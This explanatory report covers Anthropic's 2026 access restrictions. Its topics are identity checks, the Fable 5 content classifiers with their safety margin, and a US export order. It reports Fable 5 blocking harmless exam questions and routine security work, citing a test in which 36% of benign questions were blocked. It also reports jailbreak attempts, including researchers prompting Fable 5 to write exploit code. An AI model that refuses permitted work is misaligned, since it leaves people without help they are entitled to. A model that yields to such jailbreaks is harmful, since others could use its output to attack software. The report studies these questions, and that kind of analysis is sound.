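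By then Alibaba had told its employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July. Belanger quotes a company memo that cites "back-door risks". Anthropic's ownership rule, read literally, already barred those employees from using the tool.

The best outside evidence that Anthropic removed the code comes from the Chinese vulnerability database. According to Chow, it listed releases 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. The database's operators had no obvious reason to clear newer releases if the markers were still there. Anthropic's release notes do not record the removal. Its *v2.1.197*, dated 30 June, mentions only a new model, Claude Sonnet 5. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates the following release to 1 July, which fits Shihipar's promise of a release "tomorrow" better, but it does not mention the markers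 either. The database's range suggests that 2.1.197 was the first release without the markers, though Penligent notes that Anthropic has not confirmed which release it was.

Shihipar did not describe the stronger mitigations. In a separate publication that Penligent cites, Anthropic said it used classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting to find signs of distillation in API traffic, including coordinated activity across many accounts. Such checks can run entirely on Anthropic's servers, where outside developers cannot reverse-engineer them. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company used a range of evolving detection systems against unauthorised access, including identity verification.

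## Identity checks on users

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. A document is harder to fake than a location signal, but it mainly proves who someone is, while Anthropic's country list restricts access by where they are. In autumn 2026, users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed Russian or Chinese passports. Some of them said they lived in countries where Claude is available.

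### What Anthropic asks for

The April version of Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card ready. Anthropic rejects scans, photocopies and digital IDs, such as a driving licence stored on a phone. Users may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check.

The page hardly changed over the next two months. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an anonymous side-by-side comparison, shows new wording only in the instructions for appeals. On 8 June, Anthropic published a privacy policy, effective 8 July, that described the data in more detail. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the policy's new "Verification Data" category, which includes an image of the document, the information on it (such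 as the ID number and date of birth), a photo or video of the user, face geometry templates and the result of the check.

A face geometry template is a set of measurements that software computes from a picture of a face. The software compares the template from the user's selfie with the one from their identity document photo and accepts the match if the two are similar enough. If the similarity threshold is strict, the software can reject a genuine holder whose passport photo is nine years old.

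The new privacy policy covers only the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic also checks the identity of some business customers, who have separate terms. In a later version of the help page, Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and business registration number, along with a photo ID from the person completing the check.

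### What triggers a check

Both versions of the help page describe the triggers for identity verification broadly. A user may have to verify when accessing "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* notes that when Anthropic updated its privacy policy, it also did not specify which circumstances would require verification.

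According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said in June that the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. By November, the known triggers also included access from an unsupported region and unauthorised resale, according to EconoTimes. Some users who received new verification prompts that month said they had been paying customers for a year or longer.

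Checking only flagged accounts limits the number of identity documents that Anthropic collects, but the number could still be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* puts Claude's monthly users in the tens of millions. If Anthropic checked one in a thousand of 30 million users, it would ask 30,000 people for a document. Travellers, emigrants and people who use VPNs are more likely to be flagged by a location check, so they would supply a disproportionate share of those documents.

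### Where the documents go

Persona collects and holds the document images and selfies. Anthropic can open the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store the images itself. It also says it does not train models on identity data.

Anthropic is the data controller, which means it decides how the data is used and how long Persona keeps it. The April help page said Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but did not state those limits. The later version omits the sentence about deletion. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives periods for chats, feedback and flagged content, but none for identity documents such as passport images.

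On its help page, Anthropic promises that verification data will stay between the user, the company and its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires disclosure. But its privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, also allows Anthropic to share personal data with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, including to prevent serious harm or enforce its own terms. The promise on the help page is more specific, but a cautious user would want the same limit in the policy.

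### OpenAI's checks

In April 2025, a year before Anthropic's help page appeared, OpenAI announced a "Verified Organization" status that would give API customers access to some of its most advanced models. To get it, someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI's API supported. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

Despite its name, this check examined one person's document. It could slow a reseller opening dozens of accounts, but it could not show who owned the company. The rule about the issuing country also made nationality a rough substitute for location. On its face, it stopped a Chinese engineer at a Paris start-up from verifying the company with her passport, though a French colleague could use his.

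OpenAI also checks some individuals. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can correct the mistake with a selfie through Persona. In February it began letting security professionals verify their identity so that its models would refuse fewer of their cybersecurity requests.

A user who failed one of these checks typically could not use a particular model or feature, but the users who complained about Anthropic said they had lost their entire accounts.

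### What a passport can prove

A provider may need to know several different things about a user, and a passport settles only some of them.

| Fact | Does a passport settle it? | Other evidence | Role in access to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, if it is genuine and the face matches | Another photo ID | Helps Anthropic recognise someone it has already banned |
| Age | Yes | Proof of being over 18 | Users must be at least 18 |
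| Nationality | Yes for the issuing country, but the holder may have others | National identity card | None under the published regional rules |
| Residence | No | Residence permit, recent proof of address | Suggests where the person usually is |
| Current location | No | Internet address, device position | Must be a supported region |
| Employer and its owners | No | Employment contract, share registers | Can bar the user under the ownership rule |

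Nationality mattered under the export order of June 2026, but Anthropic then had no system for checking it across its users. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), Anthropic's regional policy does not mention nationality or citizenship.

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student has lived in Lyon for three years. She connects through a VPN, and Anthropic asks for her ID. Her passport, issued in Chengdu, establishes her name, age and nationality, but not that she lives in France. If the system treats the issuing country as her location, it will wrongly place her in China and close her account. The same system would admit an American in Shanghai because he has a US passport, even though he is barred.

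The passport is still some evidence of location. If, for example, 1,000 people with flagged accounts show Chinese passports, 700 might be in China and the other 300 might be permitted users elsewhere. Closing every account would then remove all 300 permitted users. Asking for proof of address could keep most of those 300 accounts open, but all 1,000 people would have to hand over another document.

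According to its help page, Anthropic asks individuals for a photo ID and possibly a selfie, but not for proof of address. A French residence permit is also a government-issued photo ID, so the student might do better with that than with her passport, but she wouldn't learn from the page that the choice could matter.

The checks on organisations leave a similar gap. A business registration number shows that a company exists, but not necessarily who owns it. The Singaporean subsidiary of a Hangzhou company could supply a valid name, address and number and still fall under the ownership rule.

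### Reports of wrongful closures

Most public evidence about account closures is anecdotes from users. Meduza describes a Reddit post by a Russian citizen who said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa. He said Anthropic charged him for his Claude subscription and two days later blocked his account, immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems.

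Chinese passport holders have reported different outcomes. According to EconoTimes, one user said they passed a check on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost their account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. If these reports are accurate, Anthropic was not automatically banning everyone with a passport from an unsupported country.

Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article. People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so the complaints don't show how often a Russian or Chinese passport leads to a closure.

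The same stories could have other explanations. Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among its reasons for bans, so someone who signed up in Moscow through a VPN could lose the account even after moving to Wellington, which is in a supported country. A user might also work remotely for a Russian company, which the regional policy prohibits. In both cases the passport could prompt a closer look at the account without being the reason for the ban.

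One user in Georgia published what he said was a letter from Anthropic's security team. According to the letter, automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations, and staff had then reviewed them. Tech Times UK says nobody has independently verified the letter. A ban that arrives within moments of an upload leaves little time for human review, unless staff had reviewed the account beforehand. Anthropic's privacy policy says the company does not make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated processing alone. It is debatable whether losing a Claude account counts as such an effect, though it could matter a great deal to a freelance programmer who depends on one.

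### Appeals and official figures

A banned user can log in to claude.ai and fill in an appeal form for Anthropic's Safeguards team. Anthropic says on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review.

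According to Meduza, one user wrote on X that Anthropic had blocked him after he uploaded his Russian passport, and that he could not restore his account by appealing. Users quoted by EconoTimes complained that they could not change the document type when asked for a second ID, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit or suspend their access instead of banning them. It could therefore suspend the Lyon student's account and ask for her residence permit before deciding whether to close the account.

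Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals on its transparency hub. For the second half of 2025, it reported more than a million bans and tens of thousands of appeals, a few per cent of which succeeded. These figures predate the identity checks and combine bans for many kinds of violation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had released no total for identity checks by 12 November 2026.

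Anthropic could better measure how many closures were wrong by drawing a random sample of closed accounts and asking their holders for proof of where they lived. Even a separate success rate for appeals after identity checks would not measure this, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and some resellers appeal every ban. Reviewers may also repeat the original mistake if they look at the same passport and ask for no evidence of residence.

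### The cost in privacy

A breach of identity records can cause harm for many years because people can't change their face or date of birth as they would a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. Some had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected, according to The Next Web.

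The law treats face data more strictly than most account data. In Illinois, a company that collects face geometry without proper consent is subject to penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to The Next Web. The state's law also requires companies to publish a retention schedule and to destroy the data within three years of a person's last interaction with them.

European law usually requires explicit consent before a company uses a face template to identify someone. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes the lawyer Tanya Chib, who argues that such consent is valid only if refusing carries no penalty. Anthropic's policy describes verification as the user's choice but does not explain what happens to someone who declines. If the account stays restricted, the choice is not very free. Anthropic could make a stronger case that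 consent is freely given by offering an equally good way to verify without a face scan.

Identity checks are especially risky for people whose government may want to harm them. An Iranian journalist in Berlin may use Claude under a pseudonym to edit articles about the security services. A check would link her account to her passport. Because Persona holds the passport image and Anthropic holds the chats, a breach at one company might not expose both. But she has to trust two companies, and she can't find out how long the record will be kept.

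Some exiles may have no usable ID. Anthropic rejects expired IDs, and since September 2023 Belarus has not let its citizens renew passports at its embassies. A Belarusian dissident in Vilnius whose passport has expired would have to return home for a new one and risk arrest. A Lithuanian residence permit might solve the problem, if he has one and Persona accepts it.

Users can fake location signals with VPNs and foreign payment cards, so Anthropic has good reason to want a stronger check. Requiring a physical document and a live face makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk. But SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, relays unconfirmed reports that sellers pay stand-ins to pass the check, leaving the account in the hands of someone other than the verified person.

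### Proving eligibility without showing a passport

Anthropic already uses a less revealing method to check age. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users can verify their age through the company Yoti. Someone who has Yoti's app can share only that they are over 18. Others can take a selfie or photograph an ID, which Yoti deletes as soon as it has checked their age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail.

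A similar check could cover residence. A government would issue a digitally signed record of a person's country of residence, which the person would store in a wallet app. When Anthropic asked whether the person lived in a supported country, the app could send a zero-knowledge proof. This would prove mathematically that the app holds a validly signed record naming a supported country, without revealing the record or the country. Anthropic would learn that the Lyon student was eligible without seeing her name, face or nationality.

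EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallet's identity record can include the country of residence. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to Google Wallet in 2025. But Anthropic's identity check still requires a physical document.

A simple yes-or-no proof would also let one eligible person use the same record to open a hundred accounts and sell them, without Anthropic knowing that the accounts were linked. The wallet could prevent this by generating a code from the provider's name and a secret on the user's device. Each person's code would stay the same at Anthropic but be different at OpenAI, so Anthropic could limit the number of accounts per person or enforce a ban without learning who the person was.

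Even then, the proof would establish residence but not current location. Unless Anthropic also checked her location, the Lyon student could use the proof to get access while visiting her parents in Chengdu, where Anthropic's rules bar her. The proof also would not show who owns her employer. People in countries without such wallets would still need another way to verify, probably with the same physical documents as today.

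## The content classifiers on Claude Fable 5

A provider that admits a user after checking location, ownership and identity can still refuse a question because of its content. Anthropic took this kind of restriction further than it ever had before with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two have identical weights and the same price. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra content classifiers. Mythos 5 has fewer of them and is open only to users that Anthropic has approved.

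### What the public version leaves out

Both models belong to Anthropic's Mythos class, the tier above its Opus models. Anthropic gave the first model in this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend critical software and infrastructure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had delayed a public release until its safeguards were strong enough.

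Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or develop rival ones. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

The fallback greatly reduces the hacking ability available to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 of the 16 steps, and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at these tasks, so the public gets roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8. The classifiers took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, probably because the early stages of such work look like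 ordinary programming.

The same document describes a biology exercise in which six teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus using Mythos 5. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Someone who wanted to engineer the fungus could benefit from the same kind of help. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new biological weapon, and gave this as the reason for the new biology classifiers.

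### Writing the rules and training the classifier

Anthropic's main classifiers are themselves language models, trained to judge text instead of answering it. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The paper's constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed subjects need as much care as the forbidden ones, because a classifier that has seen few harmless examples resembling forbidden ones will block too much.

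Next, a language model without safety training writes questions and answers, some that the constitution allows and some that it forbids. Each example gets its label from the part of the constitution it illustrates. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples, adds simulated attempts to get around the rules, and mixes in harmless text from contractors. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. In the 2025 system, one classifier scored the user's prompt and another scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

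In the last step, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 5% on single-question conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The classifiers' refusal rates depended heavily on both their training and their rules. A prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved method, with many more kinds of harmless examples and recalibrated thresholds, reduced this to about 1.74% under the same constitution. Under the narrower constitution for chemical weapons, the improved method added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In an automated test, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. The classifiers increased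 the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and their errors were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

### A cheap check in front of a costly one

Anthropic's next version of the checks used much less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question because an answer can look harmless on its own. This caught more attacks but used about 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for a way to run it less often.

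The researchers used a probe. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so that one alarming word would not be enough to get the text flagged.

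If the probe's score passes a threshold, a small language model reads the exchange and gives its own score. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, suppose a student asks how snake venom lowers blood pressure. The probe gives a score of +2 because of the subject, but the classifier gives −3 based on the whole exchange. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the system blocked only scores above 0, the student would get an answer.

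Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
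| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last design used about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also the most secure is weaker, because testers found just one fewer serious breach in it than in the exchange classifier (one versus two).

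Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two stages, but the 0.05% rate is a poor guide to Fable 5's rate because the classifier on Sonnet 4.5 screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity, including subjects that students and software engineers deal with every day.

### The safety margin

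After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, Anthropic published the rules its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to follow. The rules sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who is asking |
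| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. Their requests can be identical to a criminal's, so even a perfect content classifier would block honest work under these rules.

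The third row largely coincides with what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Classifier scores are imperfect, so some harmful requests score lower than some harmless ones. If Anthropic set the threshold where it thought harm began, it would miss harmful requests that scored just below that point, so it sets the threshold lower. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

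A simple calculation helps explain why. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *L* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful answer does 10,000 times as much damage as an unnecessary fallback. Anthropic should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A more capable model can do more damage, which raises *L*, the harm from a harmful answer, and lowers the threshold. Fallback lowers the threshold too, because the user still gets an answer from a good model, which reduces *c*, the harm from blocking a harmless request.

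Anthropic also wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed it by weeks or months. Biologists would have had only Opus 4.8 for biology under either the broad block or a delay. But a delay would have avoided interrupting their work with misplaced flags, and it would have given Anthropic time to find out how many such flags there were.

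### What a flagged user sees

Anthropic's apps automatically send a flagged request to an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response shows which model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message.

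Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. Their program receives a refusal labeled with a category, such as cybersecurity, and has to handle it. If a company builds a tutoring app without planning for this, its pupils may get no answer.

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results, material from connected services and Claude's memory of the user. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything about biology. Someone who writes only "hello" could be switched to Opus if Claude's memory contains notes on a virology project. An accountant who uploads a pharmaceutical company's annual report might also be switched because of a page on drug design. Users see a notice that the model has switched, but they may have to guess which file or note caused it.

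### Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes every session with a fallback, whether or not the classifier was right. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took it for a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. If nearly all users are harmless, most fallbacks affected harmless users, and the false-positive rate would be close to the reported figure. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many fallbacks were mistakes.

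The bigger problem is that an average over all sessions doesn't show which users get the fallbacks. If 40 of 1,000 sessions are about school biology and the rest are about spreadsheets and essays, a classifier that flags every biology session and nothing else would make Fable 5 useless for biology homework but flag only 4% of sessions.

Security staff reported many more flags than the average suggests. The practitioner in SecurityBrief UK said that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered a fallback, including CVE, the label for entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic's published rules class incident response as benign, so if Lee's description is accurate, those were false positives by the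 company's own standard. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples were spreading online within a day of the launch and that the filters appeared "quite sensitive". Like the complaints about identity checks, these examples can't establish a rate.

### A test with exam questions

seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* provides an actual count. The pseudonymous tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

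The table adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals. Each gives the range of underlying block rates that would fit the results if the questions were a random sample of their subject.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
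| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 28–45% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how many phases a mixture of three substances can have at equilibrium. An answer to either seems unlikely to help someone make a weapon.

seconds0 emphasises that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap of four questions could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the classifier did not reliably separate coursework from virology, a subject it was meant to restrict. That fits Anthropic's later statement, in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

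None of the computer security exam questions triggered a block, although security staff were complaining about the same model. These observations are compatible because the questions covered concepts, while Lee was doing practical work, and Anthropic had weighted the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers towards long tasks in which a model acts on its own.

The 36% and 5% rates are also compatible, because one is a share of exam questions and the other is a share of real sessions, each of which may contain dozens of requests. seconds0 also chose the subjects, and half of them were in or near biology and chemistry. With more philosophy and less chemistry, the overall rate would have been lower. The confidence interval does not account for that choice, or for seconds0 using the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample. The rates for individual subjects are therefore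 more useful than the overall rate.

The test is undated, but it used a version of Claude Code from before late June, so it probably measured the classifiers Fable 5 launched with. Anthropic has since changed them.

### The corrections of August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help pupils with biology. It still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

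Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with changes to the cybersecurity classifiers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, Anthropic put the reduction in false positives at 60%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before the classifier added on 30 June made flags on routine coding more common. Anthropic had also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. A classifier can have a wider margin and fewer false positives if it gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

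Part of the improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form most commercial software is sold in. Defenders usually have their own source code, which attackers usually lack. This distinction is crude, since a hospital checking a supplier's program may have only the compiled version.

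The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, right or wrong, while the 60% figure covers only false positives. Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a block on something the classifier is not meant to block, which is narrower than what customers might mean by the term. If a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question falls back to Opus, that does not count as a false positive, because the classifier is meant to block virology.

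Fable 5.2 arrived in November. Anthropic's help page lists the same kinds of blocked request for it as for Fable 5 and 5.1, and tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. The page gives no error rate for any of the three models, but it says biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, a marked change from June. But by September the classifier was supposed to block much of professional biology, so those blocks would not count as false positives.

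### Did the classifiers miss more?

A provider can always reduce a classifier's false positives by blocking fewer requests. To show that the classifier has improved, the provider must also report how many harmful requests get through before and after the change.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier in the August biology update would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% fall in fallbacks is good for pupils and patients, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any.

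Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model "fully" saturated a test of harmful examples from all the forbidden categories, meaning that the classifiers flagged essentially all of them. Another test used real coding sessions that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, however, did not catch all the forbidden searches of compiled programs.

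Outside testers also looked for misses. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to test Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. These results are encouraging, but they all come from tests. Nobody can directly count the misses in real traffic, because a harmful request that gets past the classifier isn't flagged. Anthropic says its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

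### Who bears the cost

Professional biologists lose the most from the classifiers. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Medical research overlaps with weapons research. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom, and the makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. The text of a request alone gives a classifier little evidence for distinguishing such work from an attack.

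Blocked requests often slow security staff down. An analyst responding to an intrusion may have to reword a question or continue with a weaker model, while the intruder may be using a model without such classifiers. In seconds0's test, each block produced an error message and no answer from Opus, and seconds0 warns that one such error can halt a larger job in which several automated agents work together.

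Some customers also pay for blocked requests. When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it if the classifier covers biology, distillation or AI development, but not if it covers cybersecurity. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the part already written. The Opus answer costs extra, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of sending the text to a second model.

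Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies where false positives are rarest. The first point has some merit, because attackers may need thousands of attempts, which free refusals would make cheaper. But honest users who are blocked also pay the charge. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a toxicologist whose 100,000-token set of papers was blocked before any output would pay about $1, then pay again for the answer from Opus. A researcher who ran 500 such files overnight could lose $500 before noticing.

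### Vetted access

The rules for penetration testing depend on who is asking and whether they have permission, and a content classifier can't determine either. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with programmes that verify users and then relax the content rules for them.

| Programme | Who can use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Selected defenders of critical software and infrastructure | Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards |
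| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations doing authorised security work | Fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos access to follow |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | More permissive biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Security professionals who verify their identity | Fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests |

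The Context (2026) treats the Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity programmes as two versions of one template, in which more capable models require identity verification. OpenAI's programme began by letting individual professionals verify themselves, while Anthropic's, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, began with organisations working on systems they are authorised to protect. A freelance bug hunter would find OpenAI's initial requirement easier to meet, but an organisation's contracts may be better evidence of permission, because a passport can't show whether a client has agreed to the test.

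Harmful requests should be much rarer among verified vaccine researchers than among the public, so vetting lets Anthropic relax the classifier for them. But approved accounts also become more valuable to steal, and a malicious employee at an approved laboratory would have passed the check, so Anthropic keeps some safeguards in place. At the launch of Fable 5, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry classifiers for approved biologists and leave the cybersecurity ones on.

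The programmes are least helpful to people without an institutional affiliation. A doctoral student at a large university can probably document her research, but a retired virologist or a self-taught security researcher may have little evidence of their work. Applicants also have to tell Anthropic more about themselves than ordinary subscribers do. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to enrol only a small number of biologists at first, so most would have stayed with Opus even if they were willing to be checked.

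Anthropic has also tried restricting the task instead of the person. Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan. A hospital with that plan can use the stronger model to look for flaws in its own code without joining a verification programme. But if one of its engineers asks Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in a supplier's compiled program, the request will probably go to Opus 4.8.

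## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that checks requests from all users, regardless of nationality.

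### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised his own concerns with senior officials, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

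The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic disabled both that evening and left its other models running.

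After two weeks of negotiations, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. A Canadian analyst at a power company, for example, could use the model again only if the company was on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the ban on Fable 5 stayed in place.

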